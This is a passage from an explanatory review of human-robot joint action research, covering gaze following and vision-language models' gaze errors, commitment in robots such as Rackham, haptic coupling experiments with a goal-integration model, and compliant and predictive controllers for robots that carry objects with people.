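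iCub did a little more for itself. It used a face detector to find the participant's eyes, so its eye contact depended on where the person was. But the experimenters had fixed in advance which way it would turn next, and had angled the screens to give the impression that it could see the letters. People were therefore directing their attention to a place where the robot itself was not attending to anything.

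A person's response to a robot is evidence of the robot's state only if people respond differently to robots that have the state and robots that don't. With a good enough script, a robot without the state can get the same response as one that has it. This applies even when people explicitly think about the robot's mind. *Can the robot "see" what I see?* concludes that people follow a robot's gaze depending on whether they attribute mental states to it, but that attribution can be wrong.

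Joint attention also requires the robot to respond to the person. In *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability*, Willemse, Marchesi and Wykowska (2018) had people choose between two objects by looking at one. An on-screen iCub then looked at the chosen object in 80% of trials in one condition and 20% in the other. People engaged more readily with the face that usually followed their gaze, and liked it more. The robot's behaviour depended on where the person looked, but an eye tracker supplied that information and a fixed percentage determined how often the robot followed.

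### Can AI models tell where a person is looking?

Nagai and colleagues used social reinforcement to teach a robot to follow a person's gaze, and the robot learned in stages. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes this earlier work and reports evidence that infants also learn in stages.

Detecting eye contact is fairly easy. *Toward an Attentive Robotic Architecture* cites a neural network that detects it in first-person video as reliably as expert human raters. It is harder to work out which of several objects someone is looking at. Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, are attractive for this because the same model could work out what someone is glancing at and use that to interpret a request such as "pass me that one".

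Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, took 1,360 photographs of a man looking at one of two, three or four objects on a table. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified the right object in 64% of photographs with two objects, 46% with three and 31% with four, compared with 50%, 33% and 25% for guessing. In a pilot with similar photographs, people scored 94%, 88% and 76%.

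The researchers then had the man point his head at one object while looking at another. GPT-5.2 chose the object in front of his head more often than the one he was looking at. A robot with this bias would misread a partner who faced it across a table while glancing at the left-hand door. Gaze-LLE, a model built to estimate gaze, had a similar bias. Training it on some of these photographs raised its accuracy from 16% to 34% on those where the head and eyes pointed at different objects, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of suitable training examples.

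The models in this test were told to answer without showing any reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) found that a small open model's average error in gaze direction fell from 48.5° to 30.7° when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning. Its benchmark uses ordinary photographs, in which the direction of the head is often a good guide to where the eyes are looking. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 16.4° on average and GPT-5.4 by 22.4°. The best specialised model was off by 11°, about the same as a human.

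Models judge gaze direction much better when they are trained to do it. In *VL4Gaze*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked models which of eight directions a person was looking in. GPT-5 was right 44% of the time, Claude 4 Opus 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. A much smaller open model they had trained for the task reached 85%, so poor gaze reading doesn't seem to be a basic limit of such models.

General models come closer to specialised ones on questions about two people. *Eyes on VLM* scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they found the true cases without raising false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 0.88 on whether two people were looking at each other, compared with 0.90 for a specialised model. It scored 0.72 on whether two people were sharing attention, compared with 0.82 for the specialised model. The shared-attention scores are less impressive than they look, because half the cases were positive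 and a program that always answered yes would score 0.67.

Laboratory video of infants with their caregivers is also difficult for general models. In *Automated Detection of Mutual Gaze and Joint Attention in Dual-Camera Settings*, Kosmydel, Gajewski and Białek (2026) trained a model that detected joint attention with 78% accuracy. Llama 4, an open general model, reached 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. Both systems used single pairs of video frames, which can show that a child and parent are looking at the same toy but give little evidence that each knows the other is looking.

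A robot can use a person's gaze without having to read their eyes. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that receives a person's gaze from a first-person view and finds the same target in its own camera image. The person can then indicate one of several similar objects, or change the target partway through a task. Gaze works here as a pointer, which the robot can follow without joint attention.

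### What a robot needs to track a commitment

A robot that knows where its partner is looking may still not know what the two of them have agreed to do. *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action* (Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) imagines a person and a robot stacking four blocks and putting a pyramid on top. Each might be unsure whether the other wants to build the tower. They might not know how to divide the work, such as whether the partner should stack a block that falls on the far side of the table or hand it back. Even if they agree about all this, they might not know that they agree. These uncertainties are worse with a robot, because people have poor intuitions about what it can see and do.

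Commitments reduce this uncertainty. For Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, a commitment exists when one party has assured another that it will act in a certain way, the other has come to expect this, and both know it. On their view, commitments create expectations that you may feel entitled to hold someone to. For example, if a friend won't give up her seat to an elderly passenger, you may feel entitled to say something. By contrast, if a friend who always drinks beer orders something else, you may be surprised, but you have no complaint.

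Their example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a space museum from 2002 to 2005. Rackham already represented its own commitment to a tour, whether the visitor knew about it, and whether the visitor had agreed to come. But it used this information mostly at the start. Its designers noticed that visitors lost interest unless the robot kept showing that it knew where they were. Under the new proposal, the robot would represent two expectations and manage both throughout the tour.

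| When | The visitor should follow | The robot should match the visitor's pace |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Asks the visitor to follow | Offers to go faster if the visitor is in a rush |
| On the way | Checks that the visitor is still following | Moves back and forth to show that it is still adapting |
| When something goes wrong | Stops, looks back and waits | Notices "Wait for me!" or a collision, and apologizes |
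| To put it right | Approaches and asks if everything is all right | Changes its speed |

A robot also needs to signal when a task ends. Fernandez Castro and colleagues cite a rule from Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intention that a team member who privately discovers that the goal has been reached must let the others know. Without this rule, a robot helping a person carry a table through a door might let go when it saw that the table was through, while the person was still lifting.

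Fernandez Castro and colleagues had not implemented their framework when they published it. A robot built this way would have an internal record that served some of the functions of a commitment, which is more than the scripted robots had. But its "expectation" that the visitor will follow could be as simple as a distance limit that makes it stop and look back. Researchers could test this by comparing how the robot responds to a visitor who agreed to the tour and to a stranger who happened to walk behind it for a while, much as psychologists compare children who have and haven't agreed to play. If the robot waited for both, it would be tracking distance rather than an agreement.

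### When a robot seems to make an effort

In *Feeling committed to a robot*, Powell and Michael explain why designers might want people to feel committed to a robot. The feeling could make people more patient when the robot works badly, and keep them alert when it works so well that the job becomes boring. It could also make them more willing to put effort into teaching the robot.

To measure people's sense of commitment, Székely and Michael, in *Investing in Commitment*, made a two-player version of the video game *Snake* that became more boring as each round went on. They recorded how long players continued before pressing a "finish" button, which they could do at any time. Players continued longer when their partner seemed to be making an effort. In *The perception of a robot partner's effort elicits a sense of commitment*, Székely, Powell and colleagues (2019) told players that their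 partner was a humanoid robot connected over the internet. These players also continued longer when they saw what they took to be signs of the partner's effort.

iCub has produced a similar effect in person. In an experiment by Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, in *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, the robot and a participant took turns teaching each other new skills. When iCub repeated a demonstration, it either slowed down for the learner or sped up. People put more effort into teaching the robot if it had slowed down for them.

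Persistence is only indirect evidence that people feel they owe their partner something. A hard-working partner may also make a game seem more worthwhile, or make quitting seem rude to the experimenter. In *The fruits of our labour*, an experiment without robots, participants drummed with one partner who adapted to their timing and one who didn't, then pressed a key repeatedly to earn something for each. Those who believed both partners could adapt averaged about 256 presses for the adaptive partner and 203 for the other. The averages were closer, at about 235 and 217, among those who believed the unadaptive partner was unable to adapt. People therefore seem to respond partly to whether a partner is willing to adapt, and not just to how pleasant the partner is to work with.

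A person who slows down for a learner gives up some time and attention, so slowing down is a fairly good sign of willingness. It is harder to interpret in a robot, which may lose nothing by slowing down, and a company could program it to do so just to keep customers from giving up on its product. Slowing down would be more informative if the robot did it only when a particular learner was struggling. Experimenters could compare that robot with one that slowed down on a fixed schedule, to find out whether people feel more committed to the robot that responds to them.

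## What two people tell each other through force

A scripted robot can slow down or look up at the right moment without responding to anyone. A response is harder to fake when both partners hold the same object, because each feels how the other reacts to every push and pull. To study this kind of contact, researchers give two people handles attached to motors. The motors record the forces between the partners and can also create or remove a connection between them, or replace one partner with a recording.

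### A crank with two handles

In *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams* (2008), Kyle Reed and Michael Peshkin had 15 pairs of people turn a crank, with a handle for each partner, to a target as fast as they could. The pairs were 8.5% faster than the same people working alone, although partners tended to regard each other as a hindrance. In most pairs, one partner did more of the speeding up and the other more of the braking. Nobody had assigned these roles, and the partners could only have worked them out through the crank.

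The pairs' extra speed may not mean much, because two people have more muscle than one. Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026), in *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, also note that an explicit reward for moving faster may have influenced the pairs' result. The division of labour is more interesting, because each partner had to leave out part of what they would have done alone.

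Reed and Peshkin then had a robot replay one of these roles. The people at the other handle believed their partner was human, but they didn't take up the matching role and were no faster than people working alone. So neither the extra force from a partner nor the belief that the partner was human was enough to make people faster.

One explanation is that both partners have to develop their roles. A person who leaves the braking to a partner has presumably learned over many turns that the partner will brake. The robot's role was fixed, whatever the person did. The replayed forces may also have differed from human ones in a way that affected people's movements without their noticing.

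### An elastic band that nobody noticed

Ganesh, Takagi and colleagues (2014), in *Two is better than one*, connected people without telling them. Each participant held a handle under a table, in the dark, and used it to keep a cursor on a moving dot. The two partners had separate screens that showed the same dot, and neither could see the other's cursor. In half of the one-minute trials, motors simulated an elastic band between their hands. At the stiffness used most often, 120 newtons per metre, partners whose hands were 1 cm apart would each feel a pull of 1.2 newtons, about the weight of a small apple. The band was soft enough that both people still had to follow the dot themselves.

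Participants knew that the person opposite was working on the same task. They knew only that the forces came from outside and would sometimes help and sometimes disturb them. Across four versions of the experiment, only two of 54 participants had realized by the end what the forces were.

People tracked the dot more accurately when the band joined them to someone better at the task, and the better the partner was, the more they gained. More surprisingly, they also improved when the partner was worse than they were. As with iCub's eye contact, people misjudged the effect of the interaction, and all of them thought they had done worse in the trials with forces.

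The researchers then replaced the live partner with recordings. Some participants felt forces recorded from an earlier pair who had followed the same dot, and they tracked worse than they did alone. For others, the band connected their hand to the recorded path of someone who had practised alone. Participants who were worse than the recorded person improved, though less than they would have with a live partner, and those who were better became less accurate. Like Reed and Peshkin's robot, the recordings applied force to participants but didn't respond to them.

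Ganesh and colleagues also attached some people directly to the dot, so that the force always pulled them the right way. Most of these participants realized what was happening, and all of them found the task easier. But they improved less than people joined to another novice at the same gap in performance. Experts, whose average error was 1.3 cm compared with 5.1 cm for novices, also helped less than fellow novices at the same gap. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that people's movements rely on an unconscious expectation that whatever they are attached to will move much as they do, and that a fellow novice fits this expectation best.

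In five of the ten pairs with an expert, the expert knew about the connection. This made no significant difference to how much the novice gained, though with five pairs in each group, only a large difference would have been significant.

### Four models of what passes through the band

If the band only pulled, it should help the worse partner and hold back the better one. *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements* (Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues, 2017) compared simulations of four explanations with results from 18 people who did the tracking task in pairs.

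In all four models, a person steers by the gap between where the hand is and where it should be. The motor command *u* depends on this gap in position, velocity and acceleration:

*u* = −[*L*₁ × (position gap) + *L*₂ × (velocity gap) + *L*₃ × (acceleration gap)]

The three *L* values set how strongly the person corrects each kind of error. The models differ only in the observation, *z*, that the person uses to estimate the gap. Below, *h* is the person's hand position, *t* is the target as the person sees it, *hₚ* is the partner's hand position, and *tₚ* is the target the partner seems to be aiming at. The equations leave out the random noise in each observation.

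1. No computation: *z* = *h* − *t*. Both people track the dot as if they were alone, and the band simply pulls on them.
2. Follow the better: *z* = *h* − *t* if the person's own hand is at least as close to the target as the partner's hand is. Otherwise *z* = *h* − *hₚ*, so the person follows the partner's hand.
3. Multi-sensory integration: *z* = (*h* − *t*, *h* − *hₚ*). The person aims for a point between the dot and the partner's hand, weighting each by its reliability.
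4. Interpersonal goal integration: *z* = (*h* − *t*, *h* − *tₚ*). The person works out where the partner is trying to go, and combines that with their own view of the dot.

In the simulations, the no-computation model helped the worse partner but not the better one. Following the partner's hand, entirely or in part, made both partners track worse, probably because a hand trails behind the place its owner is trying to reach. The owner sees the dot move after a delay, takes time to respond and doesn't move exactly as planned, so anyone who steers towards that hand copies these errors and adds their own. Only goal integration improved both partners' tracking, and it also fitted the human results best.

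The better partner can gain because even a poor estimate contains some new information. Suppose two people estimate the dot's position with independent errors, and that the variance of these errors, a measure of how widely they scatter, is 4 for one person and 9 for the other. In centimetres, their typical errors are 2 and 3. The best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the better one a weight of 9/13 and the worse one 4/13. The variance of the combined estimate is then:

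1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/9) = 36/13 ≈ 2.8

The typical error falls to about 1.7 cm. The worse partner gains a lot, but the better partner's error also falls, by about 17%. The actual gain in tracking would be smaller, because people also make errors when moving their hands.

This benefit depends on the partners making different mistakes. If both misjudge a sudden turn by the dot in the same way, comparing estimates won't help much. In this example, if the correlation between their errors were two thirds, the worse partner's estimate would add nothing to the better one's.

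### Working out where a partner wants to go

The force shows where the partner's hand is but not what their goal is, so the model infers the goal in stages. Because the band's stiffness is constant, a steady pull of 2.4 newtons to the left means the partner's hand is about 2 cm to the left. The model then assumes that the partner is following the same dot and steering by the same kind of rule. It compares the partner's movements with the dot's to estimate how strongly the partner corrects errors, which gives the partner's *L* values. Finally, it uses these values to infer the partner's target from their movements. If the partner pulls left harder than their distance from the dot would explain, they probably think the dot is further left.

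This is goal inference, done many times a second and without words, but it depends on the partners already having nearly the same goal. Suppose a robot using this method is carrying a table with a person, and the robot is heading for the right-hand door while the person wants the left one. When the model assumes a common target, the robot might treat the person's pull to the left as an unusual way of steering right. The tracking task avoids this problem because both people follow the same dot and can disagree only about exactly where it is.

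The evidence that people make this inference is also indirect, because nobody observed participants representing a partner's goal. Takagi and colleagues showed that the goal model fitted behaviour better than three alternatives, after tuning two parameters in each, but a fifth model might fit just as well. They leave open how the nervous system might carry out the calculation.

### A robot built on the model

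Takagi and colleagues then used the goal model to program a robot partner. It followed the dot, estimated the person's target from the force and combined this estimate with its own. Twelve people worked with it in three sessions. The robot's average error was 2 cm smaller than an average person's in the first session, the same in the second and 3.5 cm larger in the third.

People tracked the dot better with the robot than alone in all three sessions, even when the robot was worse at tracking than they were. Their improvement did not differ significantly from that of human pairs. So a machine can take one partner's place in this exchange and, unlike the robot on the crank, help the person.

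It is less clear which part of the robot's design was responsible. According to the model, the person and the robot each gain by estimating the other's goal. Takagi and colleagues did not test a robot that followed the dot through the same band without estimating the person's goal. Such a robot might also have helped people, since they could still have worked out where it was heading. The experiment therefore shows that a robot that estimates its partner's goal can be a good partner in this task, but not that it needs the estimate to be one.

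### Does the benefit last after the connection ends?

Ganesh and colleagues also reported that people who practised with a partner later performed better alone. To make the task hard to learn, they rotated the cursor's movement by 80 degrees, so that pushing the handle one way sent the cursor off almost at a right angle. Participants who were connected to a partner for half of their trials adapted to this better than those who practised alone for the same time. Takagi and colleagues, who did not rotate the cursor, also found smaller errors after practice with a person or with their robot than after practice alone.

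*Haptic human–human interaction does not improve individual visuomotor adaptation* (Beckers, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij, 2020) repeated the experiment with the rotated cursor, using 80 people in four equal groups. One group practised alone, one was connected in alternate trials, one followed the same schedule with a band about twice as stiff, and one stayed connected throughout the main practice. All four groups improved by similar amounts. The same team's earlier study, *Haptic Human-Human Interaction Through a Compliant Connection Does Not Improve Motor Learning* (2018), also found no benefit from being connected when participants learned to move against a disturbing force instead of with a rotated cursor.

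Each group in the replication had 20 people, while the original learning comparison had ten who practised alone. Beckers and colleagues also measured each person's improvement from that person's own starting point, whereas Ganesh and colleagues had used the group's average starting point. When Beckers and colleagues applied the older method to their own data, the people who practised alone seemed to improve more than both groups with intermittent connections. The result is not very secure if it changes this much with the choice of baseline. But the replication wasn't exact, since it used shorter trials and a smaller range of movement. In *Human-machine-human interaction in motor control and rehabilitation* (2021), Küçüktabak, Kim and colleagues found conflicting results on individual learning across the studies they reviewed.

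There is also a reason to expect no lasting benefit. People adapt to a rotated cursor by noticing their errors and correcting for them, so a partner who makes those errors smaller leaves them less to learn from.

The goal model explains what happens while the partners are connected, so the failure to replicate the learning result doesn't undermine it. The effect during connection did replicate. Beckers and colleagues found that people tracked better when connected to a better partner or a slightly worse one. With the softer band, however, their fitted model showed that the connection made tracking worse once the partner's error was about 30% larger than the person's own. A person who combined the two estimates perfectly would give a bad partner's estimate very little weight, but the band pulls just as hard whether or not the partner is accurate.

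### Forces from the partner and forces from the object

A tracking task has a correct answer at every moment, and each person can do it alone. Carrying a table is different because the partners have to choose among many workable movements, and each feels the table's weight as well as the other person. In *Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement* (2025), Liu, Leib and colleagues studied a task closer to carrying a table. Two people each moved one end of a virtual board up and down to roll a ball into a target area and hold it there. The ball reacted to the slightest tilt, and the partners could produce the same tilt in many different ways. A curtain separated them, and they didn't talk.

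In the first experiment, five pairs worked with and without force feedback. Feedback made no significant difference to how quickly they finished, but with it the partners spent about five percentage points more of the time tilting the board in the same direction, and less time working against each other or with only one person moving. When both tilted the board the same way, the second person started sooner after the first with feedback than without it.

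In the second experiment, participants in ten new pairs felt only the forces from their partner's movements in some blocks, and only those from the ball and board in others. The partner's forces alone improved coordination about as much as all the forces together. With only the forces from the ball and board, results were much like those with no force at all. Recorded forces unrelated to the current trial made people move more and finish later.

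This is good evidence that the useful information came from the partner. But a force always moves the hand too, so some of the improvement in coordination could be mechanical. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but think the information mattered more. The forces were small, averaging about a third of a newton in the first experiment.

One reason better coordination did not lead to faster completion is that most pairs settled on a leader, which left them less to coordinate. In eight of the ten pairs, one person made more of the movements and corrections and usually started first. Leaders made about 70% of the movement, and their share grew over roughly the first half of the session before levelling off. Leadership appeared to be slightly stronger when partners couldn't feel each other, although Liu and colleagues did not establish that the difference was statistically reliable. Game theorists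 have models of how such roles arise, but this experiment suggests that individual skill is a simple influence on who leads, since the leader in most pairs was the person who was better at the task alone.

The weaker partners did much better in a pair than alone, while the stronger ones changed little. This only partly matches Takagi's findings, although Liu and colleagues describe it as consistent with them, because Takagi's main evidence for goal integration was that the better partner improved too. Liu and colleagues' comparison also included blocks without force feedback, in which nobody could have inferred a goal from force. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the goal model, but it provides no evidence that both partners benefit when they have to agree on a method.

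Bratman's condition that partners' plans must mesh may apply here on a very small scale. Each person could tilt the board in several ways, and feeling the other's movement helped them choose ways that fitted together. Unlike the participants with the hidden elastic band, these people knew they were working together on one outcome. The instructions had given them the goal, and force helped them carry out a joint task they had already accepted.

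### A quick person and a slow one

Some people move faster than others in almost everything they do, a trait researchers call vigor. Verdel and colleagues studied what happens when a motor links a quick person to a slow one. Ten pairs turned their wrists to move cursors to targets at whatever speed they liked, first alone and then with a virtual elastic band between their wrists. As in the tracking experiments, participants didn't know about the connection. They expected assistance from a robot, and only one of the 20 realized a person was at the other end.

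The simplest possibility was co-activity, in which partners each carry out their own plan while physically connected, without adapting to each other. Earlier research had suggested that people do this in simple reaching movements when the experimenter fixes the duration, because they can't learn enough about each other's plans from the force. If it also happened when people chose their own speed, the faster partner would get ahead and stretch the band, and both would feel a strong pull. A stiffer band would make the pull stronger.

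Verdel and colleagues calculated that, for the largest movement, co-activity would produce an average twisting force of 0.1 newton-metres with the soft band and 0.23 with the stiff one. The actual force was about half the predicted value with the soft band and a tenth with the stiff one. It was also lower with the stiff band, the reverse of what co-activity predicts, and it was not significantly higher in pairs whose natural speeds differed more. One or both partners must have been adapting to the other.

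When the motors added no resistance, both partners moved faster together than they had alone. On the largest movement, the slower partners typically saved about 30% of their time and the faster partners about 20%. This rules out both a compromise between the partners' solo speeds and a follower who just matches a leader.

The slower partner nevertheless had more influence over how fast a pair moved compared with other pairs. That partner's natural speed predicted this in five of the six connected conditions, while the faster partner's did so in only one. Verdel and colleagues suggest that each partner is unsure of the other's timing, and that errors from this uncertainty build up during a long movement. In their account, moving faster keeps these errors small, but there is a limit to how much the slower partner will speed up.

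Their simulation of this idea matched the results fairly well, but they knew of no workable way to simulate two agents, so it treated the pair as one. It therefore doesn't explain how two people arrive at a common pace. Everyone also worked alone before working with a partner, so practice might account for some of the extra speed. That is more plausible for the slower partners, who were still faster when they worked alone again. The faster partners returned to roughly their original speed, which suggests the connection had been speeding them up.

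Each pair behaved much like one person with a preferred speed of its own. This resembles a collective agent as Jørgensen and colleagues define it. But almost none of the participants knew they were in a pair. Most thought they were interacting with a version of themselves or with an unpredictable robot.

### Believing in a partner is not the same as responding to one

The crank and the hidden band show that believing that one has a partner is neither necessary nor sufficient for coordinating with one. The people working with Reed and Peshkin's robot believed that they had a human partner but didn't coordinate with the robot. Ganesh's participants didn't know that they were connected, but they responded to each other's movements and, on Takagi's model, exchanged information about their goals.

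| | The other end responded to the participant | The other end was a recording or replayed a fixed role |
|---|---|---|
| Participants believed they had a partner | Reed and Peshkin's human pairs divided the work and moved faster | Reed and Peshkin's robot brought neither benefit |
| Participants did not know they were connected | In the study by Ganesh and colleagues, better and worse partners both improved | In the same study, recordings made the better performers worse |

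Across these four cases, the outcome seems to depend on whether the other end responds, not on what the participant believes about it. The comparison is imperfect because turning a crank and following a dot are different tasks. It also doesn't rule out an effect of belief, since the robot on the crank gave people nothing to coordinate with and their belief had little chance to help. A better test would use one task and one responsive partner, and vary only what participants were told about the connection.

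The hidden band also shows that two people can exchange information about their goals without having a goal together. Each person on the band wanted their own cursor on the dot. Neither intended that both cursors stay there, and neither would have failed if the other's cursor had drifted away. They don't meet Bratman's conditions, because neither intended anything about the two of them together, or Gilbert's, because neither had expressed any readiness to be committed. Even Butterfill's undemanding notion of a collective goal seems not to apply, since their movements weren't coordinated to bring about any single outcome.

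Low forces and well-timed movements are therefore evidence that at least one partner is adapting to the other, but not that the two share an intention. If one of Ganesh's participants had let go of the handle, the other might have noticed a change in the strange forces, but would have had no reason to think anyone had let them down.

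## Robots that carry objects with people

When two people carry a table, both know they are doing it together, but often only one knows where it has to go. The other finds out on the way, partly by feel. Researchers have studied how people manage this, and some have built robots to take the second person's place.

### How two people carry a table

In *Analysis of Rigid Extended Object Co-Manipulation by Human Dyads*, Mielke, Townsend and Killpack (2017) studied 21 pairs of people at Brigham Young University as they carried a wooden board 122 cm long that weighed about 10 kg. A tablet on the board showed one partner, the leader, where to take it. The follower got no instructions. In half the trials the follower also wore a blindfold, and neither partner could speak. The researchers looked at what happened when the leader wanted to move sideways.

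When two people carry a board and the leader's end drifts left, the leader may want both people to step left, or may want the board to pivot around the follower. In the trials Mielke and colleagues analyzed, followers often began to turn when the leader wanted to move sideways. The leader then flexed one arm, which twisted the board, and the follower started to step sideways instead. In the force recordings, this twist passed a set threshold just as the board began to move sideways in 35 of 46 trials. The same rule didn't pick out the start of a rotation, so a robot might be able to use it to tell the two movements apart.

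But the leader may twist the table only to keep it straight, not to signal to the follower. As Shaw, Salmon and Killpack (2025) explain in *Understanding human co-manipulation via motion and haptic information*, someone who pushes one end of a table sideways will spin it unless they also twist it the other way. A leader who gave no thought to the follower would still have to do this.

The partners also spent a lot of effort working against each other. If one person pulls with 10 newtons and the other pulls the opposite way with 5, then 5 newtons of each pull cancel out and don't help move the board. Mielke's pairs typically pulled away from each other as they moved sideways. Jensen, Salmon and Killpack (2021), in *Trends in Haptic Communication of Human-Human Dyads*, analysed data from 19 of the pairs and found opposing forces more than 70% of the time in most directions. Some engineers,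 however, have treated such forces as waste and designed robots to eliminate them.

One possible reason is that opposing forces help partners communicate, much as people can feel each other's tugs through a taut rope but much less through a slack one. Followers tended to report less confusion in pairs with stronger opposing forces. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people held up an object with a robot. They pulled on it with an average of 4.8 newtons when they could see and 8.8 newtons when blindfolded.

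People may also pull against each other to keep the board and themselves steady. If they did it mainly to communicate, they should do it more when they can't see or speak. In Jensen's data, the peak opposing twist rose in those trials, but the peak opposing force did not rise significantly. The link with confusion also relies on a single questionnaire answer from each follower. A robot that cancelled every opposing force might remove something its partner uses, but these studies don't show that it would.

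Pairs took 47% longer on average when they could rely only on touch. Shaw and colleagues tested which movements people can communicate by touch. In 16 groups of three, volunteers took turns carrying a 25 kg table while wearing virtual reality headsets that showed the destination only to the leader. For most movements, the groups got the table close to its destination within 15 seconds at least 94% of the time. The exception was tilting the table so that one person's end was higher than the other's. A leader with one follower managed this in 45% of attempts in one direction and 34% in the other, but two people who both knew the goal always succeeded.

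Followers seem to assume that a table should stay level. So part of what looks like communication through the table may be a good guess by the follower, and a robot without the same assumptions would have to learn more from the forces. The table's velocity was generally the best guide to where the leader was taking it, except at the start of a movement, when the table has barely begun to move and a follower most needs to know where it is going.

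### Yielding to a push

Many robots that carry things with people use compliant control, which makes the robot yield to the forces a person applies. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) reviews two versions. Impedance control makes a robot behave as if a spring and a shock absorber held it in place, so it gives when someone pushes it. With admittance control, the robot measures the force on it and calculates how to move in response.

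Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, use admittance control for a wheeled robot with one arm. In each direction, the robot updates its velocity as follows:

new *v* = *v* + (*F* − *D* × *v*) × Δ*t* ÷ *M*

Here *F* is the measured force, *v* is the current velocity and Δ*t* is the time between updates. *M* is a mass and *D* is a drag. Designers can choose both without regard to the robot's real weight. Yang and Mavrogiannis set *M* to 2 kg and *D* to 25 newtons for each metre per second of speed. The robot updates 500 times a second, so Δ*t* is 0.002 seconds.

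Suppose the robot is standing still and the person starts to push with a steady 10 newtons.

1. At the first update there is no drag, because *v* is zero. The new velocity is 10 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 0.01 metres per second.
2. At the second update, drag takes away 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 newtons, so the robot gains slightly less speed than before.
3. The robot stops accelerating when the drag equals the push, at 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 metres per second. By this equation, it gets 95% of the way there in about a quarter of a second.
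4. When the person stops pushing, *F* is zero and the drag brings the robot to a halt just as quickly.

In practice the robot responds a little more slowly because it smooths the sensor's readings, and it ignores forces below 5 newtons. Even so, a heavy robot can feel like a light trolley with stiff wheels.

The equation has no term for a destination, a wall or a plan, so a purely compliant robot has no plan that could conflict with its partner's. The person has to keep pushing with 10 newtons to keep the robot moving at 0.4 metres per second, and has to decide when to turn and then pull the robot round. When Yang and Mavrogiannis tested this controller on its own, the robot tended to get stuck in corners until the user worked it free.

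Song, Liang and Zheng (2025), in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a similar problem with robot arms. A compliant arm yields when someone pushes it aside, but then usually returns to its original path, as if the push had been an accident. Their robot instead estimates where and how hard the person touched it and uses this to plan a new path, so the person can correct its motion with a brief push and let go.

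### How it feels to carry something with a robot

In *Haptic Communication in Human-Human and Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, Allen, Rogers and Short (2025) compared human and robot partners. They recruited 17 pairs of people and made one person in each pair the leader and the other the follower. The leader had a card showing a path with six legs and had to guide a small board along it. The follower wore a blindfold, and nobody spoke. Each participant did three paths with their human partner and three with a robot, in the same role both times.

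The robot was 1.5 metres tall, with one arm and a face made of lights. When it followed, it moved according to the force on its wrist and ignored forces under 2 newtons. The experimenters blindfolded it to make it seem more like the human follower. When it led, it moved the board along a preplanned path and took the same time whatever the person did.

Participants rated how fluent each partnership was, from 1 to 5.

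| Participant's role | Average rating with a human partner | Average rating with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4.29 | 2.63 |
| Follower | 3.71 | 3.31 |

People preferred human partners in both roles, but the gap was much larger for leaders, even though the robot responded to the person only when the person was leading. A blindfolded follower mostly has to go along with the board, while a leader has to make the partner move in a particular way. Some leaders pushed, felt no response, pushed harder and overshot, then had to pull the board back, but others led the robot without much trouble. A better controller might reduce this problem, so the ratings apply to this robot and not to compliant robots in general.

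Researchers often use the time a task takes to measure how well a person and robot work together. In this experiment, completion time predicted almost nothing about how fluent the work felt. The correlation between the two was −0.09 among human pairs and −0.24 when people led the robot, and neither was statistically significant. Smoothness was a somewhat better predictor, since the board accelerated more than three times as hard on average in the lowest-rated trials as in the highest-rated ones. But the correlation across all trials was only about −0.1, so smoothness explains little of the difference between trials.

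Allen and colleagues also expected to find "previews", small changes in the board's acceleration shortly before it changed direction. They saw some in the human pairs, but not before every turn, even in the trials that people rated most fluent. The missing previews are only weak evidence that people don't give such signals, because the sensor on the board took just two to five readings a second and could easily have missed a quick tug. Mielke's sensors, which took a hundred readings a second, did pick up a pattern before sideways moves.

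### Predicting how a pair will move

Yang and Mavrogiannis wanted a robot that still yields but does more of the work. Their system, PROACT, adds a prediction to the compliant controller. They trained a neural network on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying an object like a stretcher. Given the object's last three seconds of movement and the next stretch of the route, the network predicts how a human pair would move the object over the following second. The robot uses the first step of each prediction and makes a new prediction 20 times a second.

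The robot then adds the predicted velocity to the velocity from the compliance equation. If the network predicts 0.5 metres per second forwards and the person isn't pushing or pulling, the robot moves at that speed. If the person pulls back with a steady 5 newtons, the equation contributes −0.2, and the robot slows to 0.3. The person no longer has to produce all of the robot's motion by pushing or pulling, but can still change it.

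Six members of the researchers' group tested the robot by carrying a storage container with it around several corners. None had used the system before, and nobody told them which controller was running. They made 108 trips, 36 with each of three controllers. The first only complied with its human partner. The second added a planner that the researchers had designed by hand, without data from human pairs, to make quick progress along the route. The third was PROACT.

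| Controller | Trips completed | Average time | Average force | Interaction work | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance alone | 36 of 36 | 20.1 s | 13.4 N | 115.4 J | 0.50 m/s² |
| Compliance and planner | 35 of 36 | 18.8 s | 9.3 N | 59.2 J | 0.84 m/s² |
| PROACT | 35 of 36 | 17.5 s | 8.2 N | 47.1 J | 0.84 m/s² |

Interaction work combines the force at the robot's gripper with the speed of movement, summed over the trip. It is high when the person has to haul the robot along. PROACT cut it by 59.2% compared with compliance alone. The hand-designed planner cut it by 49%, so most of the reduction came from having the robot drive itself along a known route. Learning from human pairs cut the work by a further 20% compared with the planner. That could be useful, but the result is preliminary because the study had six users.

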